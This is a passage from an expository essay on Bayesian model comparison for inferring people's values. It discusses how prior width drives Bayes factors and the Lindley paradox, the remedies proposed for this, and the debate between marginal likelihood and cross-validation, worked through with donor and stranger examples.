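Comparing hypotheses by marginal likelihood requires meaningful priors over their parameters. MacKay insists on *proper* priors, whose probabilities add up to one, because marginal likelihoods and Occam factors are meaningless without them. Ramachandran and Amir allow an observer who doesn't know how large rewards can be to treat all rewards as equally probable, with no limit on their size. Such a prior can still be used to rank reward functions, but it gives no usable score for comparing planners. Even a proper prior can be arbitrary. Jefferys and Berger could justify their range by looking at Venus and Mars, whereas Evans and colleagues used uniform priors between chosen limits, and it is hard to see what they could have observed to determine how much a meal at a cafe could be worth.

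The coherence argument also takes the list of hypotheses as given. MacKay describes inference as open-ended and expects scientists to invent new hypotheses when the old ones prove inadequate, but Bayes' theorem provides no method for inventing them. Marginal likelihood can be expected to find the truth with enough data only when something close to the truth is on the list. Orseau and colleagues knew which hypothesis was missing for the triangle that changed its target, because they had chosen its path.

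Finally, the hypotheses must predict different observable behaviour. An observer could distinguish the generous donor from the reluctant one only because there was a corner where donors could avoid the collector. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and a model could predict all of that person's smoking and still be wrong about what they value.

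## The objection that the answer depends on the prior

Jefferys and Berger could vary the width of their prior on the Newtonian theories and still find that Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein. In many other cases the width decides the outcome. Two observers with the same data and the same list of hypotheses can get Bayes factors that favour different hypotheses, only because one of them allowed for larger parameter values.

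### Why more data do not remove the prior

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone gives any weight to strangers. On 100 occasions, the researcher measures how many cents the person would give up for a stranger to receive a dollar. (A negative answer means the person would pay to prevent it.) The answers average 6 cents, with a standard deviation, s, of 20 cents. The standard error of the average is 20/√100, or 2 cents, so the average is three standard errors above zero (z = 3). If the true weight were zero, an average at least this far from zero would turn up about three times in a thousand.

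The hypothesis "no weight" fixes the true average at zero, while "some weight" lets it take any value, with a parameter prior shaped like a bell curve centred on zero. The prior's width, t, is the standard deviation of that curve. If t is 20 cents, the researcher thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true average lies within 20 cents of zero.

If the researcher takes "some weight" for granted and only wants to estimate it, the width of the prior hardly matters once it is large. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The data make almost all values outside the range from 0 to 12 cents implausible, and a wide bell curve is nearly flat over that range. Doubling the width halves the curve's height there, but it also halves the total, so the division cancels the change.

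That total is the marginal likelihood, and in a comparison of hypotheses nothing cancels it. For large samples, the earlier approximation (best-fit likelihood times Occam factor) becomes

p(D | M) ≈ L(ŵ) × p(ŵ | M) × √(2π) × s/√n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting weight and L(ŵ) is the likelihood there. The prior enters through p(ŵ | M), its height at ŵ, and collecting more data does not change that height. Doubling a wide prior's width therefore halves the score, whether the researcher has a hundred answers or a million. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, remarks that this can surprise people who are used to estimation, where the influence of the prior usually dies away. He quotes the statistician Robert Kass, who complained that Bayes factors are "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically".

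### The Lindley paradox

For this kind of problem the Bayes factor in favour of "no weight" has an exact formula:

BF₀₁ = √(1 + nt²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nt²/(s² + nt²)].

The exponential term measures how badly zero fits the data. With z = 3, it never falls below about 1/90. The square root is the Occam penalty on "some weight", and it grows without limit as t increases.

| Prior width | Estimated weight, assuming "some weight" | Bayes factor |
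|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1.2 ± 0.9 cents | 2.2 to 1 for "some weight" |
| 5.7 cents | 5.3 ± 1.9 cents | 18 to 1 for "some weight" |
| 20 cents | 5.9 ± 2.0 cents | 8.6 to 1 for "some weight" |
| 2 dollars | 6.0 ± 2.0 cents | 1.1 to 1 for "no weight" |
| 20 dollars | 6.0 ± 2.0 cents | 11 to 1 for "no weight" |

From the third row to the last, the estimate changes by less than a tenth of a cent, while the Bayes factor changes by a factor of 95. The data count against "no weight" in every row under a significance test, which does not use the prior. The Bayes factor favors "no weight" in the last two rows, so they are cases of the Lindley paradox.

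Lovric (2025) proves in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that, in this model, any result more than one standard error from zero has exactly one prior width at which the favoured hypothesis changes. Here that width is 1.80 dollars, nine times the noise. The evidence for "some weight" peaks at a width of 5.7 cents, and no bell curve centred on zero can raise it above 18 to 1. Changing the width can therefore eliminate the evidence for a flexible hypothesis, but can strengthen it only up to a limit.

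Lovric also argues that defensible priors can lead to opposite conclusions. With 50 observations and z = 2, a prior width of 0.8 times the noise favours an effect by 1.2 to 1, and a width of 1.5 times the noise favours no effect by 1.5 to 1. Neither Bayes factor should persuade anyone of much. A second example, with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, is more serious. A prior width of a twentieth of the noise favours an effect by 1.6 to 1, but a width of twice the noise favours no effect by nearly 21 to 1.

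### A fixed width and a growing sample

The statistician Dennis Lindley reached the paradox another way in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957). He kept the prior fixed and asked what happens as the sample grows while the result stays just significant at the 5 per cent level. If the sharp hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, its probability is 37 per cent after 100 observations, 50 per cent after 300, 85 per cent after 10,000 and 95 per cent after 100,000. He applied this to telepathy experiments in which a subject guessing at random would be right one time in five. He calculated that a just-significant result from 48 guesses should leave an open-minded person's view unchanged.

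Lindley spread the rest of the probability evenly over an interval but left the interval's length out of his formula, in effect setting it to one. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out the same year. Once the length is included, the answer depends on it, and an infinite interval gives the sharp hypothesis a probability of one whatever the data, which Bartlett called "silly". Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, complains that later writers have confused the two results. Lovric would keep Lindley's name for the effect of increasing the sample size and Bartlett's for the effect of widening the prior.

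Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that increasing n and increasing t have the same effect in the formula, because they appear only as nt²/s². As the table shows, with the width held at 20 cents and z at 3, the odds are 8.6 to 1 for "some weight" after 100 answers, 1.1 to 1 for "no weight" after 10,000, and 11 to 1 for "no weight" after a million.

These results are much easier to accept, however, when the sample grows and z stays fixed. For z to stay at 3 over a million answers, the average has to shrink to 0.06 cents. A prior with a width of 20 cents gives a weight that close to zero only about one chance in 400, so the data fit "some weight" poorly as well. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Harold Jeffreys derived this behaviour in the 1930s and considered it correct. He thought a fixed number of standard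 errors should count for less in a larger sample.

One might attribute the problem to testing a value of exactly zero. Lindley defended giving a single value its own probability when that value is special, as in genetics, where genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently. It is much less clear that anyone's concern for strangers is exactly zero. Lovric would replace the point with an interval, such as "less than a cent either way", which reconciles the Bayes factor with a significance test of the same interval.

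But this does not remove the dependence on width. Suppose the sceptic's hypothesis becomes "hardly any weight", a bell curve with a width of 1 cent. If the width of "some weight" is 20 cents, the data favour it by 3.9 to 1. If its width is 2 dollars, the data favour "hardly any weight" by 2.4 to 1, and at 20 dollars they do so by 24 to 1. Wagenmakers and Ly note that in general the paradox needs only a sceptic whose prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's.

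### Vague priors in practice

People who do not want to prejudge a question often choose a very wide prior, which is common advice for estimation. When hypotheses are being compared, however, a very wide prior favors the sharper one. An *improper* prior, such as one that is flat over an unlimited range, is worse still, because its height is arbitrary. Multiplying that height by a thousand changes no estimate but multiplies the Bayes factor by a thousand. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) adds that a flat prior is the limit of ever wider bell curves only in terms of the posterior. The Bayes factors from those curves do not approach anything usable.

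Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, put the general complaint most clearly. They accept the mathematics but object that marginal likelihood depends strongly on aspects of the prior that barely affect the conclusions drawn within each hypothesis, so analysts have had little reason to choose those aspects carefully. They also criticize vague priors in estimation. Under a flat prior, an estimate one standard error above zero implies odds of about 5 to 1 that the effect is positive, and they think anyone who regularly bet at those odds would go broke. Vague priors therefore harm estimates as well as Bayes factors, which weakens the case for treating only the estimates as safe.

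In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, a paper for astronomers who study planets around other stars, Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025) simulated data from a sloping line plus a wave. They then compared a hypothesis with a slope to one without. The Bayes factor for the slope was 2,465 with prior widths of 2 but 9.89 with widths of 1,000, though the posteriors were "largely identical". Both results correctly favoured the slope, but a reader would treat odds of 10 to 1 very differently from odds of 2,500 to 1. They also warn that a popular computing method runs faster with narrower priors. A researcher who narrows the priors for convenience raises the score, and may not think the change worth reporting.

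The same arithmetic applies to ordinary experiments. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI systems reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compared several conditions with a baseline. For one condition, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference roughly doubled each time the prior width doubled, rising from 4.56 to 9.11 to 17.70 as the width went from 10 to 20 to 40, even though the data stayed the same.

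### Why this matters more for values

People have some idea of how many cents others would give up for a stranger, so they can argue about a prior on cents. Reward functions usually have no such unit. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten does not change which option is best. In a Boltzmann-rational model, multiplying both the rewards and the temperature τ by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can infer from behaviour only the ratio of reward to temperature or, equivalently, the product of reward and precision.

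Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options that are equally good for them, one of which also benefits a stranger, and picks the kinder option 65 times. The "no weight" hypothesis implies an even chance of picking either option. The "some weight" hypothesis adds an amount w to the value of the kinder option, and the researcher gives w a bell-curve prior with a width of 1, which looks modest. The researcher also has to set the temperature, τ. The data favour "some weight" by about 16 to 1 when τ is 1 and by 2 to 1 when τ is 0.1, but they favour "no weight" by 5 to 1 when τ is 0.01. The fitted chance of a kind choice is 64 or 65 per cent at all three temperatures.

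All three researchers would report the same prior on the reward weight w. But their priors on w/τ, the only quantity that affects the choices, would differ in width because they set the temperature τ differently, which many would regard as a choice of units. Estimating τ from the same choices doesn't help, since they carry no information about w and τ separately. The researcher would also need a prior on τ, and the two priors together would determine the width.

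It helps if the person sometimes has to give up points so that a stranger gains some, because their own points can then serve as the unit and w becomes an exchange rate, like the cents in the first example. Somebody still has to decide how large that rate might be, and do the same for guilt, pride, loyalty and any other motive in the hypothesis. If a hypothesis has four more motives than its rival, making each of those four priors ten times wider divides its marginal likelihood by about 10,000, because the effects multiply.

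The objection is weaker when comparing two hypotheses that each have one free weight. If the researcher sets both priors to allow a similar spread of behaviour, most of the effect of prior width cancels. The objection is therefore strongest when someone asks whether a motive exists at all, or whether a richer account of a person justifies its extra parameters.

### Whether the dependence is a fault

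Some defenders of marginal likelihood reply that it should depend on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues do not consider this dependence a flaw, because the prior is part of the hypothesis being tested. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, agree that someone who changes the prior is asking a different question and should expect the answer to change.

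The strangers example supports them. With a width of 20 dollars, "some weight" gives only a 4 per cent probability to weights within a dollar of zero, so it implies that the person would almost certainly make large sacrifices to help strangers or to harm them. An average of 6 cents is evidence against that, and "no weight" should be preferred. Robert makes a similar point about unlimited priors, arguing that someone with no idea what the alternative predicts is in no position to choose it.

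In this sense the arithmetic is right.

A researcher who asks whether someone cares about strangers usually means "more than nothing", which doesn't specify how wide the prior on the weight given to strangers should be. If the width came from a software default, the Bayes factor correctly compares "no weight" with a hypothesis, but not one that anyone proposed.

### Where a width could come from

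The natural remedy is a defensible prior. Bartoš and colleagues list theory, logic, earlier data and expert judgement as possible sources. Thorngren and colleagues give the example of searching for planets by the wobble of their stars, where astronomers have thought about their priors carefully enough to use Bayes factors with confidence. The nearest equivalent for values would be to measure many other people first and use the spread of their weights as the width of the prior for the next person.

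Yao and Gelman doubt that personal judgement alone can justify a prior. They argue that if people could write down an unassailable prior from introspection, they could just as well look at the data and write down the posterior. They prefer to treat a prior as an assumption that can be checked like any other.

Statisticians have also looked for default widths. A popular one, which goes back to Jeffreys, is the noise in a single observation. In the strangers example that is 20 cents, which gives the ratio of 8.6 to 1. Cousins finds it odd to praise the Occam factor as a central feature of Bayesian logic and then let the measuring apparatus determine its size. This is even odder for values, because if the person's answers had been twice as erratic, the default would have allowed for twice as much generosity or spite, although erratic answers are no evidence of either.

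### Letting part of the data set the width

Two other methods use some of the data to replace a vague prior with a definite one. An *intrinsic Bayes factor* sets aside a small training sample, updates the vague prior on it, and compares the hypotheses on the remaining data. In the strangers example, one answer is enough to turn a flat prior into a bell curve centred on that answer, with a width of 20 cents. The result depends on which answer the researcher sets aside. An answer of zero gives 9 to 1 for "some weight", and an answer of 40 cents gives 1.2 to 1. The method therefore averages over the possible training samples, which gives about 6 to 1 if the answers follow a bell curve.

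A *fractional Bayes factor* avoids choosing a sample. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power b, uses that as the training data, and scores the hypotheses on the rest. With a flat prior, the formula becomes

BF₀₁ = exp[−(z²/2)(1 − b)] / √b.

The data favour "some weight" by 8.6 to 1 if b is 1/100, the equivalent of one answer, and by 18 to 1 if b is 1/10.

Both methods give a usable answer from a prior that would otherwise give none. They replace one conventional choice, the width of the prior, with another, the size of the training sample, which affects the answer over a narrower range. Lovric notes that they solve only the problem of the widening prior. With z held at 3 and b equal to one answer's worth, 10,000 answers again favour "no weight" by 1.1 to 1. The methods also lose part of the original case for marginal likelihood, because their score is no longer the probability that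 a hypothesis gave to all the data in advance. The conditional marginal likelihood that Lotfi and colleagues propose for a different purpose is similar in this respect.

### Reporting the whole range

A researcher can also show how the Bayes factor changes across a range of priors instead of choosing one. This takes seconds when the model has one parameter and there is a formula for the Bayes factor. In a complicated model, each new prior used to require repeating the whole computation, but two methods published in 2026 avoid most of that work.

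Bartoš and colleagues treat the width itself as an unknown, make every width in some range equally probable, and fit this larger model once. The posterior density of each width is then proportional to the marginal likelihood at that width, so that

BF(t) = BF(t₀) × p(t | D) / p(t₀ | D).

One ordinary Bayes factor at a reference width t₀ therefore determines the entire curve. In the strangers example, a width of 20 cents would be 9.5 times as probable as a width of 2 dollars, which is the ratio of their Bayes factors. The method works best when only one or two features of the prior vary.

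The researchers tested the method on nine published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Computing the Bayes factor separately for ten prior widths took about 13 minutes. The new method took less than a minute, and one version added only a second to a single fit. At almost every width, the Bayes factor favoured a real effect by more than 100 to 1. When the researchers allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to around 1 or below. A conclusion can therefore hold at every prior width tested and still depend on another assumption that wasn't varied.

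Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, recompute the marginal likelihood under a new prior by reusing parameter values already sampled from the posterior and reweighting each one by the ratio of the new prior to the old. In an example from cosmology, this took 10 to 30 minutes on one processor core and used up to 6,000 times less computation than starting again. The method fails when the new prior favours values that the old sample hardly covers, and their procedure includes a check for when the full computation is needed.

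The result still depends on the range. *Just the Facts* correctly reports that its pattern of results held at all three widths, but those widths span only a factor of four. In one condition, the Bayes factor for "no difference" was 8.53 at the largest width and 2.11 at the smallest. Halving the width once more would probably have brought the Bayes factor close to 1.

### When nobody can defend a width

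If nobody can defend a particular prior, nobody has stated a complete hypothesis, so replying that the prior is part of the hypothesis does not answer the objection. Informed priors are unavailable by assumption, and the intrinsic and fractional methods offer only a convention. Researchers can still report the range if they can defend its limits, which is easier than defending a single figure.

One way to judge prior widths is to work out what each implies about behaviour. In the example with 65 kind choices out of 100, setting τ to 0.01 gives w/τ a width of 100. This implies a 96 per cent probability that the person has at least a 99 per cent chance of choosing the same way on each occasion. With a width of 10, that probability is 65 per cent. Someone who thinks people are less consistent than that about small favours to strangers can reject both widths without knowing what utility is measured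 in. For widths between 0.5 and 3, the data favour "some weight" by a factor of between 7 and 19, so the choice of width within that range affects the strength of the evidence but not which hypothesis it supports.

If the favored hypothesis changes within the range of defensible prior widths, the data have not settled the question, and the researcher should say so and collect more. If the true weight is 6 cents, 400 answers will put the average about six standard errors from zero. The odds for "some weight" are then about 3 million to 1 with a prior width of 20 cents, and still 33,000 to 1 with a prior width of 20 dollars.

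If the true weight is zero, the evidence builds far more slowly, and the argument about the prior's width can go on indefinitely because someone who believes there is some weight can always propose a smaller one. A better question is then how small a weight would make no practical difference. If the answer is 2 cents, 1,600 answers would bring the standard error down to half a cent, and an average close to zero would settle the matter under any reasonably wide prior.

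## The objection that explaining past choices is not predicting new ones

Even when everyone accepts an observer's prior, the observer must decide what to use the winning hypothesis for. Helping the donor, or planning around the donor's habits, requires predicting what the donor will do next. Lotfi and colleagues object that marginal likelihood scores a hypothesis as it stood before the data, whereas a helper will use it after updating on the data. A hypothesis with a low marginal likelihood can still predict the donor's next choices well after that update.

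### A worse forecast with a better score

Suppose the donor gives on nine mornings in ten over the long run. One hypothesis fixes the chance of giving at 0.8, which is slightly too low. The other starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. In the table, the donor gives on exactly nine of every ten mornings.

| Mornings so far | Chance of a gift tomorrow (fixed) | Chance of a gift tomorrow (open) | Bayes factor |
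|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.0 to 1 for fixed |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2.4 to 1 for fixed |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.1 to 1 for fixed |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.9 to 1 for open |

The open hypothesis gives better forecasts from the tenth morning on, but marginal likelihood favours the fixed hypothesis until after the sixtieth. Early forecasts count as much towards the score as late ones, so the open hypothesis needs dozens of slightly better forecasts to make up for its poor first few.

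Lotfi and colleagues found a much larger gap in a simulation. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves at nine frequencies, with the higher frequencies contributing less. They compared a hypothesis that included all nine frequencies with one that included only the lowest three, which could not reproduce the true curve. The log marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the nine-frequency hypothesis and 53.8 for the three-frequency one, giving odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the wrong hypothesis. Given more than 50 points, the nine-frequency hypothesis predicted the next point better on average, but the three-frequency hypothesis had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points.

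The nine-frequency hypothesis had a poor prior, which allowed the high frequencies to be as strong as the low ones. When Lotfi and colleagues gave it a prior that matched how they had generated the curve, it predicted well at every sample size, and its marginal likelihood rose to about that of the simpler hypothesis. Fifty observations had already been enough to correct for the original prior when forecasting, though a defender can say that the low marginal likelihood correctly reflected a bad prior. Lotfi and colleagues add that people compare hypotheses precisely when they are unsure which prior is reasonable.

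A rich account of a person's motives is probably in the same position as the nine-frequency hypothesis. It allows for many motives, most of them weak, and nobody knows in advance how weak. An observer who has seen only a few dozen choices could reject it in favor of a cruder account that predicts the person less well.

### Priors that miss the best explanation, or copy the data

Marginal likelihood can also favour a prior that practically rules out the best explanation. Suppose someone always buys from the same shop, and an observer wants to estimate how much weight they put on loyalty. Weights between −1 and 1 explain the purchases moderately well, weights between 9.5 and 10.5 explain them 20 times better, and all other weights explain them very badly. The observer compares two bell-curve priors centred on zero, with widths of 1 and 10.

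The narrow prior gives a probability of 0.68 to the moderately good weights and practically none to the best ones. The wide prior gives 0.08 to the moderately good weights and 0.024 to the best. If we set the likelihood of the observed choices to 1 under the moderately good weights and 20 under the best, the narrow prior scores 0.68 and the wide prior scores 0.08 + 20 × 0.024, or 0.56. The narrow prior has the higher marginal likelihood, even though an observer who had started with the wide prior would now be 86 per cent sure of the best weights.

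With twice as much data of the same kind, the best weights would be 400 times better than the moderate ones, and the marginal likelihood would favor the wide prior by 14 to 1. Lotfi and colleagues describe this pattern in general terms and also expect it to disappear as data accumulate.

The opposite mistake is to build the prior around the data. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over curves defined by an average curve and a rule for how closely neighbouring points resemble each other. They generated 100 evenly spaced points and fitted two versions to the first 50 by maximising marginal likelihood. The version with a flat average curve did not extrapolate especially well, but its stated uncertainty was reasonable. The version that used a small neural network as its average curve made wrong and very confident predictions beyond the fiftieth point.

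The Occam factor penalises only the parameters that marginal likelihood averages over, so it did not prevent this. The researchers had chosen the network's settings to maximise the score, and the Occam factor does not penalise settings chosen that way. An observer does much the same thing by reading a year of someone's diary, writing a detailed account of that person's values and calling it a prior.

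MacKay advised researchers to look for new hypotheses with higher marginal likelihoods if they find that marginal likelihood is a poor guide to predictive performance. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this could easily lead to overfitting. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, a higher marginal likelihood implies a lower ceiling on a hypothesis's expected error on new data. But the proof assumes that researchers fixed the hypothesis before seeing the data. Comparing k hypotheses adds log k to the complexity penalty in the formula for the ceiling, or about 6.9 for a thousand hypotheses. Tuning a prior continuously amounts to comparing infinitely many hypotheses, so the guarantee no longer holds.

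### Leaving out the early forecasts

Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the *conditional marginal likelihood*. The observer updates each hypothesis on the first m − 1 observations without scoring it, and then scores its forecasts of the rest:

log p(dₘ, …, dₙ | d₁, …, dₘ₋₁, M) = log p(dₘ | d₁, …, dₘ₋₁, M) + … + log p(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁, M).

This is the earlier sum without its first m − 1 terms. Suppose the donor has given on 27 of 30 mornings, including nine of the first ten. If the observer uses the first ten mornings only for updating, the remaining twenty favour the open hypothesis by 1.2 to 1, whereas the full marginal likelihood favours the fixed one by 2.4 to 1. In the simulation with waves, using about 85 of the 100 points only for updating also reversed the result, so that it favoured the nine-frequency hypothesis.

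The result depends on which observations come first, so Lotfi and colleagues average it over several random orders. It also depends on m, the number of observations set aside. If the observer sets aside only the first two mornings, when the donor gave both times, the fixed hypothesis still leads by 1.3 to 1.

Lotfi and colleagues also used the conditional score to tune models for tasks that differed somewhat from the training task. In one test, a model had to estimate the head angle of people in photographs, none of whom it had trained on. Tuning by the conditional score instead of the ordinary one cut the average squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 in one version and from 0.10 to 0.076 in another. But the reported margin on the 0.066 was 0.08, so the improvement is uncertain. In a second test, models trained on one collection of handwritten characters had to recognise characters from another.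 Accuracy rose by 2.3 and 1.0 percentage points in two versions and fell by 0.3 in a third.

The conditional score does not prevent overfitting. Someone who adjusts a prior to maximise the score is fitting the later observations instead of the earlier ones, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this.

*Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) identifies another case in which the conditional score fails. A hypothesis can predict badly because its prior conflicts with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or because no setting of its parameters is true, which more data cannot fix. If one hypothesis has the worse prior and the other is further from the truth, their ranking reverses at some point. Because the conditional score adds up a whole run of forecasts, it can still favour the hypothesis that will predict worse from now on if the reversal comes late in that run. In the simulation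 with waves, the reversal came at about 50 data points, so an observer who had 60 points and updated on only the first 30 might well choose wrongly.

Kirsch also distinguishes scores for single observations from scores for whole sets. The arithmetic that Lotfi and colleagues give can be applied to a donor with two charities. An observer considers two hypotheses equally probable: the donor gives to the library with probability 0.9 and to the animal shelter with probability 0.1, or the other way round. The donor then gives to both. Each gift on its own had a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.25. But the probability of both gifts together was only 0.09, because each hypothesis gave one of them a probability of just 0.1. Marginal likelihood, conditional or not, uses the 0.09, while a test that scores each new observation separately uses the 0.25. The two methods can therefore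 rank hypotheses differently even after the same updating.

### Neural networks and the Laplace approximation

The dispute began to matter in practice when researchers started using marginal likelihood to choose between neural networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate it for large networks from the training data alone. They reported that their method outperformed cross-validation and manual tuning on standard tests, including image classification.

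Lotfi and colleagues repeated the set-up with 25 networks of different sizes, which sorted small images into 10 or 100 categories. They varied the prior's precision (a higher precision holds the networks' parameters closer to zero), using values that included 100, 0.1 and 0.001. At 100, networks with higher estimated marginal likelihoods tended to classify new images more accurately. As the precision fell, this correlation turned increasingly negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy at every precision.

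Tuning the prior separately for each layer of the network restored a positive correlation. Tuning one precision for the whole network restored it only when the comparison included both types of network in the study. Among the convolutional networks alone, the correlation stayed negative. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory gives no rule for how many features of the prior to tune.

In another experiment, they trained six networks, ranging from 62,006 to 20 million parameters, on sets of 250 to 45,000 images. Marginal likelihood correlated positively with performance on new images when the training sets were small and negatively when they were large.

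These 2022 results concern small image classifiers, and they mix two problems. Nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood of such networks exactly, so both teams used the *Laplace approximation*, which finds one peak of the posterior, fits a bell curve to it and treats the volume under that curve as the whole integral. This works well when the posterior has a single sharp peak but can be badly wrong when it has several.

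Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the data have mean sin(w) and the prior on w is flat between −α and α. Because the sine function repeats, the values of w that fit the data recur at regular intervals. Widening the range lowers the height of the prior but includes more of these values, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation counts only one peak, so it makes a hypothesis with a range a hundred times wider look a hundred times worse, even though the two are about equally good.

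Value hypotheses often have several peaks, because very different motives can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's four-state world has three possible rewards. If their peaks were of equal size, an approximation that found only one would understate the marginal likelihood by a factor of about three, making the hypothesis look worse than it should.

But the approximation does not explain all of the disagreement, because Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the marginal likelihood exactly, as they did in the simulation with waves and most of their other examples. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2023), a study of methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees, also concluded that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the model that best approximates the truth. It recommends cross-validation that leaves out one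 observation at a time.

### What prediction leaves out

Defenders of marginal likelihood can accept most of this and reply that prediction was never the only aim. Suppose we roll a fair 100-sided die 10,000 times. One hypothesis is that the die is fair, and the other is that each face has its own frequency, with all combinations of frequencies equally probable beforehand. The Bayes factor will typically favour the fair die by roughly 10⁸⁰ to 1, and after 100,000 rolls by roughly 10¹³⁰ to 1.

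Cross-validation gives a different result. If we leave out each roll in turn, fit the flexible hypothesis's frequencies to the others and predict the missing roll, the total log score for the fair die is about 50 higher after both 10,000 and 100,000 rolls, so the difference per roll shrinks from 0.005 to 0.0005. By then the fitted frequencies are almost equal, and anyone who only wants to predict more rolls has almost no reason to choose between the two hypotheses.

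The methods agree if the die is loaded. If half the faces come up three times as often as the rest, the flexible hypothesis leads by about 0.13 per roll under cross-validation, and both methods favour it more strongly with more rolls.

But the fair-die hypothesis has implications beyond the rolls. If it is true because the die is symmetrical, someone who measured the die with callipers would find equal faces. The flexible hypothesis does not imply this. It had to be fitted to thousands of rolls before it matched what the fair-die hypothesis predicted from the start, and that difference is evidence about the die itself.

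A hypothesis about a person can also imply what that person would do if circumstances changed. A donor who gives on half of all mornings may be deciding by coin toss, or may have a habit of giving half the time. After a few hundred mornings, the two hypotheses give almost the same forecast for tomorrow, but only the first implies that the donor would behave differently after losing the coin.

### The dispute over cross-validation

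Psychologists and statisticians argued about this in 2018 and 2019. In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) considered a general law, such as "all ravens are black", and data that contain no exceptions to it. They proposed three requirements for any method of comparing models: the data should support the law at every sample size, the support should grow as confirming cases accumulate, and it should grow without limit.

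For a donor who has never refused, we can compare the law "always gives" with a rival hypothesis that leaves the chance of giving open. After n gifts the Bayes factor for the law is n + 1, so a thousand gifts favor it by 1,001 to 1. Cross-validation predicts each gift from all the others and multiplies the probabilities, and the resulting ratio never exceeds e, about 2.7 to 1. As a weight between 0 and 1, this gives the law at most 0.731, however many gifts the observer sees.

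The ceiling is e^b, where b is a parameter of the rival's prior and equals 1 when the prior is flat. With another common prior, for which b is one half, the support falls with each gift after the first, from 2:1 towards 1.65:1. Each further gift adds evidence for the law but also brings the rival's predictions closer to the law's, and with this prior the second effect is larger. The blog *Bayesian Spectacles* summarises two further examples, a chance of exactly one half and an average of exactly zero. In both, the limiting weight is 0.731 whatever the prior.

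Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, replied that nobody should use cross-validation this way. They reject the idea that a single number can settle which hypothesis to choose. In their view a researcher should look at the difference in scores for each observation, work out how uncertain the total is, and select neither hypothesis if there is no clear winner. (They also recommend a different way to calculate weights, which gives the law a weight of 1 in this example.)

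Vehtari and colleagues also think the ceiling is harmless. The flexible hypothesis contains the law as a special case, and once its parameter has settled near the law's value, the two are hardly distinct. They see little difference between reporting that the chance is one half and reporting that it is unknown but very close to one half. For prediction they usually prefer the flexible version, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty.

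Estimating a probability to within a small distance ε takes a number of observations proportional to 1/ε². They expect cross-validation to need far more than that before it can select the right hypothesis with confidence, and they accept this in exchange for not having to trust any model.

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) answered that the two sides have different goals. An engineer may be content with a black box that predicts well, but psychologists build models whose parameters stand for mental processes, and they want to know which theory is right. Prediction matters to them mainly as a test of the theory.

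For value hypotheses, each side is right about some comparisons. The argument of Vehtari and colleagues is convincing when the question is whether someone puts no weight on strangers or a weight of a hundredth of a cent, because the difference matters to no one. But the coin and the habit are different mechanisms, and they remain different hypotheses even when their forecasts for ordinary mornings converge. Reward functions are more like the coin and the habit, since people infer them to find out what someone wants, and often to act in situations where there is no record yet.

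Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, is sceptical of the simple examples used by both sides. If the donor refuses once in a million mornings, "always gives" has a marginal likelihood of zero and is certain to lose to a hypothesis under which "never gives" was initially just as plausible. Yet any sensible person would say that "always gives" was very nearly right. A law that allowed for occasional lapses would avoid the problem, so Navarro does not think the example discredits Bayes factors. Navarro argues that almost any method gives bad results in some artificial case, so we learn little from such cases about which method to use on real questions.

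### When circumstances change

Navarro's more important complaint is that both methods define generalisation too narrowly. Statisticians usually test a model on new data from the same source, whereas scientists want theories that hold in new situations. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of how animals learn to associate events, fitted the results of existing experiments, but Navarro is more impressed that it predicted effects nobody had yet looked for.

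One of Navarro's own studies shows that a representation chosen on good statistical grounds can fail on a new task. Navarro and a colleague, Michael Lee, asked people how similar nine items were, made up of three shapes in three colours. The best statistical criterion they knew of selected a representation with four dimensions, two for shape and two for colour. But when people had to sort the same items into categories, models using that representation did very poorly. People were attending to single features, such as whether an item was a circle, and none of the four dimensions represented such a feature. A representation with six dimensions, one for each shape and colour, worked, although the similarity judgements had given no reason to add the extra two.

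The same thing can happen with values. Suppose an observer has watched the donor on 100 mornings, and a colleague was nearby on 98 of them. One hypothesis is that the donor is generous and gives with probability 0.9 whoever is there. The other is that the donor wants approval and gives with probability 0.9 when the colleague is present and 0.5 otherwise. The donor did not give on either of the two mornings without the colleague.

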